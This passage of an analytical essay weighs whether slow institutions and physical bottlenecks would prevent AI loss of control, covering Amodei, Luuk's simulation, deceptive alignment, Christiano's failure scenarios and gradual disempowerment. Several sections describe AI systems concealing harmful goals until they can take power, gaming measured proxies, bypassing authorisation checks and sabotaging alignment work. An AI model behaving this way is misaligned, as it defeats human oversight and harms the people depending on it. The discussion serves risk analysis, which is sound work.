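Some of the caution is sensible. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is of little use to a doctor who hasn't spotted it yet.

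Narayanan and Kapoor infer from this that people can stay in control. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing without limit. But they argue that a capable system is dangerous only if it also has power, and that people decide how much power to give it. Before an organisation lets an AI make important decisions, the AI has to do well at less important ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips stole them instead, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

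"AI as Normal Technology" proposes audits, live monitoring, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what each system can reach, instead of having a person approve every action. Where a job needs superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers already build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts while people run the plant.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement would change much, because an AI can't remove an outside obstacle by improving its own design. A better model would still have to wait for a hospital's ethics committee, for example. But in a footnote to the guide, they admit that they are more likely to be wrong about all of this if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

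Besides slow diffusion, their argument about control assumes that an AI gets power only when people decide to give it some, and that good behaviour in small matters predicts good behaviour in large ones. A system that was only pretending to share its owners' goals would behave well in every low-stakes job until it had enough power to stop pretending. We would therefore expect ten years of faultless service from either an honest system or a patient dishonest one.

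Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem, because developers can look inside their own systems and use other AIs to help catch a deceptive one. They may be right, but then the protection comes from the inspections rather than the slow rollout. A slow rollout gives inspectors more time, which is valuable mainly if their methods improve during it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will ever be much more capable than people who use AI. As a test, they predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The tie between bots and professional forecasters in summer 2026 is consistent with this, since Narayanan and Kapoor think good human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. The bots' recent rate of improvement suggests they might move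 clearly ahead over the next few years. If they do, one of the assumptions behind the case for easy control will have proved false.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't show they will stay gradual or that AI resembles earlier inventions in other ways. Unlike electricity, for example, AI might be able to redesign a factory by itself.

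### When an AI needs no wide adoption

New technologies take decades to spread because millions of people and firms have to change what they do, but several of the most worrying uses of AI involve far fewer people and firms.

An AI developer can use a new model for its own research without finding customers, getting regulatory approval or redesigning a factory, and its staff are probably the most experienced AI users in the world. AI and AI research could therefore improve each other substantially inside a handful of companies while hospitals were still testing older models. The 40-year wait for gains from electricity is weak evidence of how long that would take.

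Armed forces are another exception. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and needs its own study. That is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but it is a major omission from an argument about control. A defence ministry can give an AI access to weapons without waiting for the public to change its habits, and it may skip the gradual testing that Narayanan and Kapoor describe if it fears a rival.

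An AI might also take access that nobody has given it. In tests during 2026, AI models acted on real outside systems without authorisation. To break into the computers of a company that isn't a customer, an AI may need only an internet connection and one badly protected machine. Political influence can also depend on a few people, which is why Kokotajlo thinks an AI could gain decisive power before it speeds up growth.

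Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that we should protect the targets of attacks. Email filters stop many fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, and better-secured power stations are safer from every kind of attacker. They also expect AI to help defenders find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

But defences also have to spread through the economy, and they meet the same obstacles. The guide's example of slow modernisation is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious cost. An organisation that takes twenty years to replace its main computer system may take just as long to replace the insecure parts. If technology spreads slowly everywhere, defenders are at a disadvantage against an attacker that doesn't need it to spread.

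### How intelligence works around bottlenecks

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei takes a position between Yudkowsky's and Kelly's. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that other limits on progress would keep extra intelligence from helping much.

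He lists five limits. Processes in the outside world take time, such as growing cells and building machines. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where brilliant people have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a superb mind could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. People impose limits through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Finally, physical laws set some absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

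Amodei expects these limits to matter most at the start, and he expects AI to find ways around many of them over time. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they once had to learn from live animals, or build instruments to collect missing data. They might also improve the clinical trial system, or find places that run trials with less bureaucracy.

Drug trials, for example, could finish sooner without any single step getting faster. Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs work only a little, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether they work at all. As a rule of thumb, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect. If an AI found a drug with five times the effect, researchers could test it on about a twenty-fifth as many patients. They would still have to wait for the drug to act, but would spend much less time recruiting people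 and arguing over ambiguous results.

He estimates that such an AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. The difference comes from experiments that have to be done in sequence. If a discovery needs eight experiments in a row and each takes three months, one laboratory needs two years to make it. A thousand laboratories could make a thousand such discoveries in those two years, but they couldn't make any one of them sooner.

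A commenter in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that the remaining delays are as firm as Amodei thinks. The commenter argues that AI would put far more thought into each bottleneck than our whole civilisation has put into any subject, and so doesn't see how anyone could be confident that no way around it exists. That is a fair reply to a claim that the delays can't shrink, but it gives no reason to think they would shrink to days.

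Amodei is describing the limits on an AI that does what people want, so his list needs adjusting before we apply it to loss of control. He says an aligned AI wouldn't want to break laws or harm people to get results sooner, and that with an unaligned one we are back to discussing risk. Four of his five limits would restrict a hostile AI as much as a friendly one, but the fifth, the constraints people impose, would restrict it only as far as people could enforce them. Society's slow procedures may therefore delay a cure for cancer more reliably than they would delay an attack.

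Curing diseases is also a different goal from taking power. To cure most diseases, researchers have to make many discoveries and prove that each treatment is safe. An AI that wanted power might need only one advantage, and it wouldn't have to satisfy a medical regulator. So we can't treat Amodei's guess of five to ten years for transforming biology as the minimum time for a takeover.

### Luuk's simulation

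In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk of the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu tries to calculate how much being smarter helps when every idea has to be tested. Luuk treats discovery as a search through a pool of mostly useless ideas. The searcher picks one, spends a fixed amount of time testing it, and moves on.

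Intelligence in this model is a number, β, between 0 and 1. It is the probability that the searcher picks the best idea available. Otherwise the searcher picks at random. If r is the share of ideas in the pool that are productive, the chance that the next pick is productive is

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

Suppose that one idea in ten is productive, so r = 0.1. A very intelligent searcher with β = 0.9 has a chance of

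0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91

and an ordinary one with β = 0.1 has a chance of

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

The intelligent searcher therefore finds productive ideas about 4.8 times as fast. If half of all ideas were productive, it would be only 1.7 times as fast, because guessing would work well. If one in a hundred were productive, it would be 8.3 times as fast. However hard the problem is, the advantage can never exceed a factor of 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1).

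Luuk then simulated searches in which some ideas couldn't be tested until others had succeeded. He ran six scenarios 100 times each at five levels of intelligence. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital setting and 100 in the physical one. Even a searcher that always chose the best available idea needed 902 units to finish in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. This illustrates Kelly's objection, although most of the gap follows from the assumption that physical tests take 100 times as long.

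Luuk also required authorisation at ten key points. A step that needed authorisation took 20 times as long as usual in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. The table shows each searcher's average time to finish.

| Setting | Ordinary searcher (β = 0.1) | Intelligent searcher (β = 0.9) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
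| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

In the digital setting, authorisation made the intelligent searcher take nearly five times as long, but the ordinary searcher only 1.6 times as long. The intelligent searcher spent little time on useless ideas, so waiting made up most of its total time, though it still finished well ahead of the ordinary searcher.

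The extra 41 units in the digital result are equivalent to about two authorisations per search. If a test took one minute and an authorisation took a day, the intelligent searcher would spend about ten minutes searching and two days waiting. If officials used AI to approve each request within a minute, almost all of that delay would disappear. Slow approval would be a protection here, and a government that sped up its approvals without improving its checks would lose that protection.

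But the simulation assumes that nobody can avoid the delays. The searcher can postpone an authorisation, and does so when easier steps are available, but it can't forge one, steal a password, persuade an official or find a route that needs no approval. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about whether an AI could do those things. The results therefore show how much a compulsory delay would slow an AI that had to obey it, but not whether a hostile AI would have to. Luuk acknowledges that such boundaries can't stop an AI that gets past them before anyone responds, and that this is most likely in purely digital settings.

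Physical tests raise a similar difficulty. Luuk keeps the time per test fixed and calls this the model's strongest assumption. He argues that a faster testing method would itself have to be tested at the old speed. It would, but perhaps only once. Suppose a project needs 20 consecutive tests of 100 days each, or 2,000 days in total. If researchers first spent 300 days developing a method that cut each test to 10 days, they would finish in 500 days. Luuk accepts that better instruments could speed up later tests and that his simulation leaves this out.

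The limit of 9 also depends on numbers that Luuk chose rather than measured. Nobody knows which value of β best describes an ordinary human researcher. If it is 0.009 instead of 0.1, the limit rises to 100, and the simulated advantage in the physical setting rises from 8.9 to 55.

Luuk draws a further conclusion, which he calls the fast-takeoff dilemma. In one scenario, the searcher already has most of the necessary knowledge and faces few useless ideas. The intelligent searcher finishes in 12.2 units and the ordinary one in 22, only a 1.8-fold advantage. Adding many useless ideas raises the advantage to 7.5-fold, but mainly because the ordinary searcher now needs 97.8 units. The intelligent one needs 13.1, slightly more than before, so a large advantage doesn't imply that the AI has become any quicker.

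For loss of control, though, the total time a plan takes usually matters more than how much time greater intelligence saves. If a dangerous plan needs only a dozen quick steps, people have very little time to react, even if a less intelligent AI could complete it almost as soon. Luuk's dilemma weakens the claim that superintelligence would make everything fast, but it is less reassuring when the remaining steps are already few and short.

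### How fast an AI-run industry could grow

Some plans for taking control would need a lot of physical equipment, such as robots, power stations and weapons. An AI that relied on human workers for this equipment couldn't safely get rid of those workers, so how soon it could do without people would depend on how fast it could build its own industry.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of a century of technological progress in less than ten years is mainly about research. Forethought lists drone swarms and nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that might result, but somebody would still have to mass-produce them. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine that step in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which describes robot factories that build more robot factories.

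Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to begin by telling each human worker what to do and how to do it better. They think this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. They estimate that a fully automated industry using roughly today's physical technology could double in size about once a year. Much later, nanotechnology might allow doubling times of days or weeks, which some small organisms already achieve.

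Doubling every year would be extremely fast for an economy but slow for a takeover. Suppose an AI-run industry starts with a thousandth of the world's present industrial capacity. It would need ten doublings to match that capacity, which would take ten years at one doubling a year. If the first doubling took a year and the technology improved so that each later one took 20 percent less time than the one before, the ten doublings would take about four and a half years. If each doubling took a week, they would take ten weeks.

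A government would have plenty of time to notice in the first two cases, because thousands of factories and their electricity use are hard to hide. It could cut off their power, and workers could walk out as long as the factories still employed people. In the last case, if an institution took three months to respond, the AI's industry would already have overtaken the rest of the world's.

Davidson and Hadshar think a faster industrial explosion would, other things being equal, let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to takeover depend on new physical infrastructure. They also expect industry and research to speed each other up. Some technologies may hardly advance until robots have built the laboratories to test them, which supports Kelly for the early years. After that, new factories would supply more computer chips, which would run more AI researchers.

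But an AI might not have to match the world's industry before people lost control of it. It might need only enough robots and power stations to keep its own computers running, or enough weapons to deter an attack on them. If a ten-thousandth of the world's industrial capacity were enough, the AI in this example would have it from the start.

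## Routes to loss of control that do not need slow institutions

Physical bottlenecks give people more time to stop an AI, but that time helps only if people notice the danger and want to act. To separate failures to notice or to want to act from slowness, suppose that governments and companies could investigate, decide and act within one day of recognising a danger, if they wanted to. Suppose also that AI systems have the abilities and goals assumed in each argument, and that people are as perceptive and self-interested as they are now.

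Several arguments fail if the government can act in a day. The three years needed to pass a statute no longer matter. Rapid self-improvement leaves people too little time to respond only if the warning window is shorter than a day, which is possible in a fast takeoff by Bostrom's definition but not in one that lasts months. The government could also halt a leading developer on the day it noticed the company pulling away from its rivals.

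The argument from thinking speed holds up better. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a human could do 100 days of human thinking in that one day. It would still need a plan it could carry out in a day, which rules out anything that takes months of construction.

But the day begins only when people recognise the danger. Some arguments for loss of control give reasons to think that people won't recognise it, or that they will carry on even if they do.

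### An AI that behaves well until it expects to succeed

An AI that only pretended to share people's goals would behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. People would have nothing to react to until the AI stopped pretending, and by then they might be unable to react.

Christiano explains in *What failure looks like* (2019) why training might produce such a system. Developers try a huge number of variations and keep those that score well. A system that wants influence for its own sake will also try to score well, so that developers keep and use it. Developers therefore can't use the score to distinguish it from a system that wants what they want.

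Christiano didn't know how often training would produce AI that seeks influence. One reason to worry is that many different goals would lead an AI to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a much narrower target. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending to have it. Even then, later training might strengthen a slight tendency to seek influence instead of correcting the system's imperfect grasp of the goal. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

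Ordinary use wouldn't expose such a system, but an inspection might. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 AI systems hide a harmful goal and that all 1,000 behave perfectly for ten years. The chance that any given system is dishonest is still 10 percent. If an inspection then catches 80 of the dishonest systems and never flags an honest one, 920 systems remain. Only 20 of those are dishonest, so the chance falls to about 2 percent.

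Matthew Barnett lists several inspections of this kind in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023). Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he suggests looking inside a model and using a second one to check it. Researchers could also question the first model after altering its internal numbers, or make many slightly different copies of it in the hope that an honest one will expose the rest. He doesn't claim that any of these is foolproof.

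The argument that concealment would be undetectable would be much weaker if such inspections reliably found harmful goals planted by other researchers, even as models became more capable. It would also be weaker if AI systems with bad goals usually revealed them early and clumsily. Repeated failures to find planted goals would strengthen the argument. Barnett expects this kind of evidence to accumulate over several years and regulators to respond to it. He estimates a 60 to 90 percent chance that the United States will adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035.

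Success at finding planted goals would still leave some doubt, because a goal that researchers put into a model might be easier to find than one the model acquired by itself and had a reason to protect. Christiano also points out that inspectors need to understand more than the system they inspect does. If they have to rely on AI for this, that AI may also have learned to seek influence.

This route doesn't depend on the speed of takeoff, since a patient AI could wait twenty years as easily as twenty days. A fast takeoff does increase the risk, because researchers have fewer intermediate systems to study and less time to improve their inspections.

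### When people see the danger and disagree

Christiano expects the world to be in upheaval, and probably alarmed, before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI. In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky replied that everyone could see the Covid-19 pandemic, yet governments let the FDA keep its leisurely pace and didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of their doses. He accepted that people were alarmed, in a sense, but complained that politicians didn't even discuss the measures he thought the danger obviously called for.

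The pandemic is mixed evidence about how fast governments act, because they did some things very quickly. But Yudkowsky complains mainly about their choices, and a government that acts quickly can still choose the wrong measure. Barnett is much more optimistic about regulation but shares some of this worry. He cites a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to bypass digital locks, even for otherwise lawful copying. Some people argue that the law discouraged cryptography research and so made computer systems less secure.

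An AI could also encourage disagreement. Kokotajlo thinks it might only have to support the respected people who already say that its critics are paranoid. In 2020 he described those critics as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who write blog posts. He argues that several AIs with conflicting goals would all benefit from discrediting these critics, just as European empires kept conquering other peoples while fighting one another. This could happen even if the AI had no goals of its own. A company that dismissed the risk could use its latest system to win the argument, and widespread AI persuasion could make it harder for the public to think clearly about the risk.

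The critics are no longer a tiny group and include prominent AI scientists and the heads of some AI companies, so an AI would find them harder to discredit than in 2020. But a larger group doesn't guarantee agreement. In June 2026, the White House and Anthropic disagreed about whether a way around one model's safeguards was dangerous, although nobody suggested that the model was trying to mislead them.

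Developers might continue even if they agree about the danger. Suppose two developers both believe that a disaster is 20 percent likely if both continue, 10 percent likely if only one does, and impossible if both stop. A developer that stops alone reduces the risk by 10 percentage points but gives its rival the whole market. If it cares more about the market than about that reduction in risk, it will continue. Its rival will reason the same way, even if both would rather stop together.

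A fast government could solve this problem for two companies in its own country by ordering both to stop. It couldn't order a foreign company to stop, but speed might still help two countries keep an agreement. If each could detect a violation and respond within a day, neither would gain much by cheating. The countries would still have to want an agreement and have some way to check compliance.

Disagreement can therefore lead to loss of control at any takeoff speed. A fast takeoff makes disagreement more dangerous because people have less time to gather evidence, change their minds and negotiate.

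### Sleepwalk bias

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), Stefan Schubert writes that he suspects people who predict disasters underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them, a tendency he calls "sleepwalk bias". One of his examples is the Y2K problem, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many stored only the last two digits of the year. Programmers spent years fixing the fault, and little went wrong.

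Schubert suggests two causes: extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. "There will be a disaster unless we act" can be good advice even when everyone expects us to act, but it is then a poor forecast. An alarming forecast may even help prevent the disaster by prompting people to act.

Barnett argues that many stories about AI wrongly assume "an inattentive humanity". In one story from 2022, someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets about it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert replied that people understand oil spills, and would be much more frightened by harm from a new, poorly understood technology that became more powerful every year.

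Barnett's evidence was the reaction to AI in 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain held an international summit, and leading scientists signed a statement about the risk of extinction. This happened while AI was still relatively harmless and had hardly affected the economy. That is good evidence that governments don't need a catastrophe before they pay attention, but their attention can fade. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

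Governments may also respond more strongly to shocks than to forecasts. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Americans already knew Soviet science was advancing, but they remained complacent until the launch. By 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds American research, had tripled. AI might not provide a shock of the right size. Christiano notes that if developers are good at stopping small failures early, people may never see a medium-sized one.

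Schubert doesn't claim that people always wake up in time. He lists conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster arrives too fast.
- People can't easily tell whether it is coming.
- Voters care more about other problems.
- Conflicts get in the way, or each party leaves the work to others.
- The problem is technically harder than it looked.

Institutions that could act within a day would solve only the problem of speed. An AI's concealed goal would still be hard to detect, rival developers would still be in conflict, and alignment might still be harder than anyone expected.

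Readers of Schubert's post offered cases in which people had time and still failed. European diplomats had about a month to prevent the First World War after the assassination in Sarajevo. The *Titanic* took more than two and a half hours to sink, yet many of its lifeboats left partly empty. Another reader pointed out that examples can't show how common the bias is. That would require collecting a representative sample of predicted disasters and counting how many happened.

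Sleepwalk bias is a good reason to doubt any story in which people see the danger but do little about it. It is a weaker objection to the argument from concealment, since people can't respond to a danger they haven't noticed.

### Christiano's slow failure and sudden failure

*What failure looks like* describes two forms of catastrophe, which Christiano calls going out "with a whimper" and "with a bang". Neither is a sudden takeover by a single AI, which he doesn't think is the most likely form.

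The whimper scenario begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that people care about. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than actual crimes, and an investor can see wealth on paper more easily than real control over resources. Machine learning is very good at improving a measured number because it can try a huge range of strategies. An AI told to reduce reported crime might at first do so by preventing crimes. Later it might find it easier to discourage victims from reporting them, or to hide the police's failures.

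People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures. Christiano argues that the system would eventually become too complicated for them to correct without more AI, which would also pursue something measurable. People might never agree that things had gone wrong, since many of them really would be getting richer. Some countries might slow down, but they would fall behind economically and militarily.

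A government that could act in a day wouldn't help much here, because it would never receive a clear alarm and would judge its own success by the same misleading numbers. Even if it recognised the problem, it might not be able to reverse course. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then they would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI employees could stop them from undoing the change.

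The bang requires AI systems that secretly seek influence. They make themselves useful while they are weak, then behave differently once society depends on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Christiano expects the collapse to begin during some other crisis, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, their failures put others under strain, and frightened people make things worse. Afterwards, AI systems hold much of the power, and people can't get rid of them.

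Loss of control could also happen less dramatically. Military leaders might give an order and find that nobody carries it out. They could order a response within minutes, but the response would depend on the same automated systems.

Christiano says both problems are worse when progress is fast, but that they would frighten him even if people had several years. If takeoff is too fast for AI to spread through the economy, he expects essentially the same problems to arise inside an AI laboratory.

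### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed a related argument in their 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment". It needs neither a sudden jump in AI's abilities nor an AI that plots to take over. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people's interests partly because all three depend on people. Employers need workers, ideas need people to spread them, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. AI could weaken each of these ties:

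- **Economy.** AI does more of the work and then makes more of the decisions, so people lose their wages and their say in what companies do.
- **Culture.** AI produces most of what people read, watch and talk about. Ideas that are bad for people can spread more easily, because they no longer die out when they harm the people who hold them.
- **State.** A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and uses AI as its police and civil service has less reason to keep its citizens content.

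The losses also reinforce one another. For example, people with less money have less influence over laws, and people in a culture that admires AI hand further decisions to it more easily.

Gradual disempowerment can still happen quickly. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compares it with a "slow" takeoff, which might last only a handful of years. The mechanism would work just as well over fifty years, so speed affects when people lose control more than whether they do. Adoption lag protects people here. Faster institutions might even make them lose control sooner, since a company that could reorganise itself in a day would also replace its staff sooner.

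### Would anyone stay in charge?

Davidson's main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is that some people would keep their influence. If AI does all the work, the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and by default the owners will be people. They can pay for the culture they want, and governments can tax them. He accepts that most people might lose their influence this way, but a few owners and officials would keep theirs. That would be a disaster of extreme concentration of power among humans, which is different from humans losing control to AI.

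Davidson also asks how the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies could lose control if their AI systems were aligned. He argues that they could ask a truthful AI adviser where events were heading, and would then have strong reasons to cooperate. He guesses that a disaster in which everybody loses power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

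Defenders of the hypothesis reply that formal ownership may mean little. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer decides how to spend the money. Similarly, an AI that runs a ministry might serve the ministry rather than any person in it. A critic of this comparison points out that English kings lost their power through open conflict. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II lost his throne in a revolution. If the comparison holds, people would probably notice when AI took power from them.

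Competition is the harder problem for Davidson's view. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued that competition could disempower people even if everyone had a perfectly aligned AI. A company that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Sceptics answer that a loyal AI could run a company as ruthlessly as any other AI, leaving its owners to decide only how to use the profits.

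Much depends on whether keeping people in control delays a company once or continually slows its growth. A company that spends an extra month making its AI trustworthy will be a month behind, and might catch up. But suppose human control holds a group of companies to 10 percent growth a year while fully automated companies grow by 30 percent. If the automated companies start with a tenth of the market, they will have half of it in about 13 years. At growth rates of 5 and 10 percent, this would take about 47 years. Neither side has measured how much human control slows growth, and the effect might fall to almost nothing as AI becomes easier to trust.

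Davidson also thinks people can deal with a gradual problem as it appears, because by then they will understand it better and have powerful AI to help. He doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for many years while millions of AI systems worked on alignment. Either those systems would be honest enough to make progress, or they would sabotage the work, and the problem would again be concealment. This reply is strong if people can still change course once the harm is clear, but much weaker if they already depend on AI in the way Christiano described to AXRP.

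Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the hypothesis leaves out politics. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, so in their account society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real societies have strikes, protest movements and rival factions. People also act on what they expect to happen, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. The expectation of powerful AI might therefore set off major conflicts before the AI exists. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

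He is probably right that people won't give up control without a fight. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, and the hypothesis expects AI to remove that need. Opposition would be most effective early, while the economy still depended on human work, but the harm would still be hard to prove then. A government that could act within a day could more easily turn an early victory into law, but people would have to win the political argument first.

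### Results of the one-day test

The table applies the test to the main arguments covered so far. "Survives" means only that faster institutions wouldn't defeat the argument, which may still be wrong for other reasons.

| Argument | Lag it relies on | Does it survive? | Role of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI changes faster than governments can pass laws | Reaction lag | No, unless the danger leaves less than a day | Essential |
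| AI improves itself before people can respond | Reaction lag | Only if the warning window is shorter than a day | Essential |
| A fast-thinking AI acts before people can interrupt it | Reaction lag, mainly the time people need to think | Only if it can win within a day | Essential |
| The leading AI gets too far ahead for rivals to restrain it | Copying lag | Only if its lead becomes decisive before a government can halt it | Essential |
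| Danger arrives before the economy changes | Adoption lag, or a short step from useful to dangerous AI | Only if people have no other warning they will act on | Makes it worse |
| An AI hides its goals until it can win | None | Yes | Makes it worse |
| People dispute the danger, or compete despite it | None | Yes, though fast enforcement could help agreements last | Makes it worse |
| AI pursues misleading measures, or many systems fail together | None | Yes | Makes it worse |
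| The economy, culture and the state stop needing people | None, and adoption lag delays it | Yes, unless people resist early enough | Mainly affects the date |
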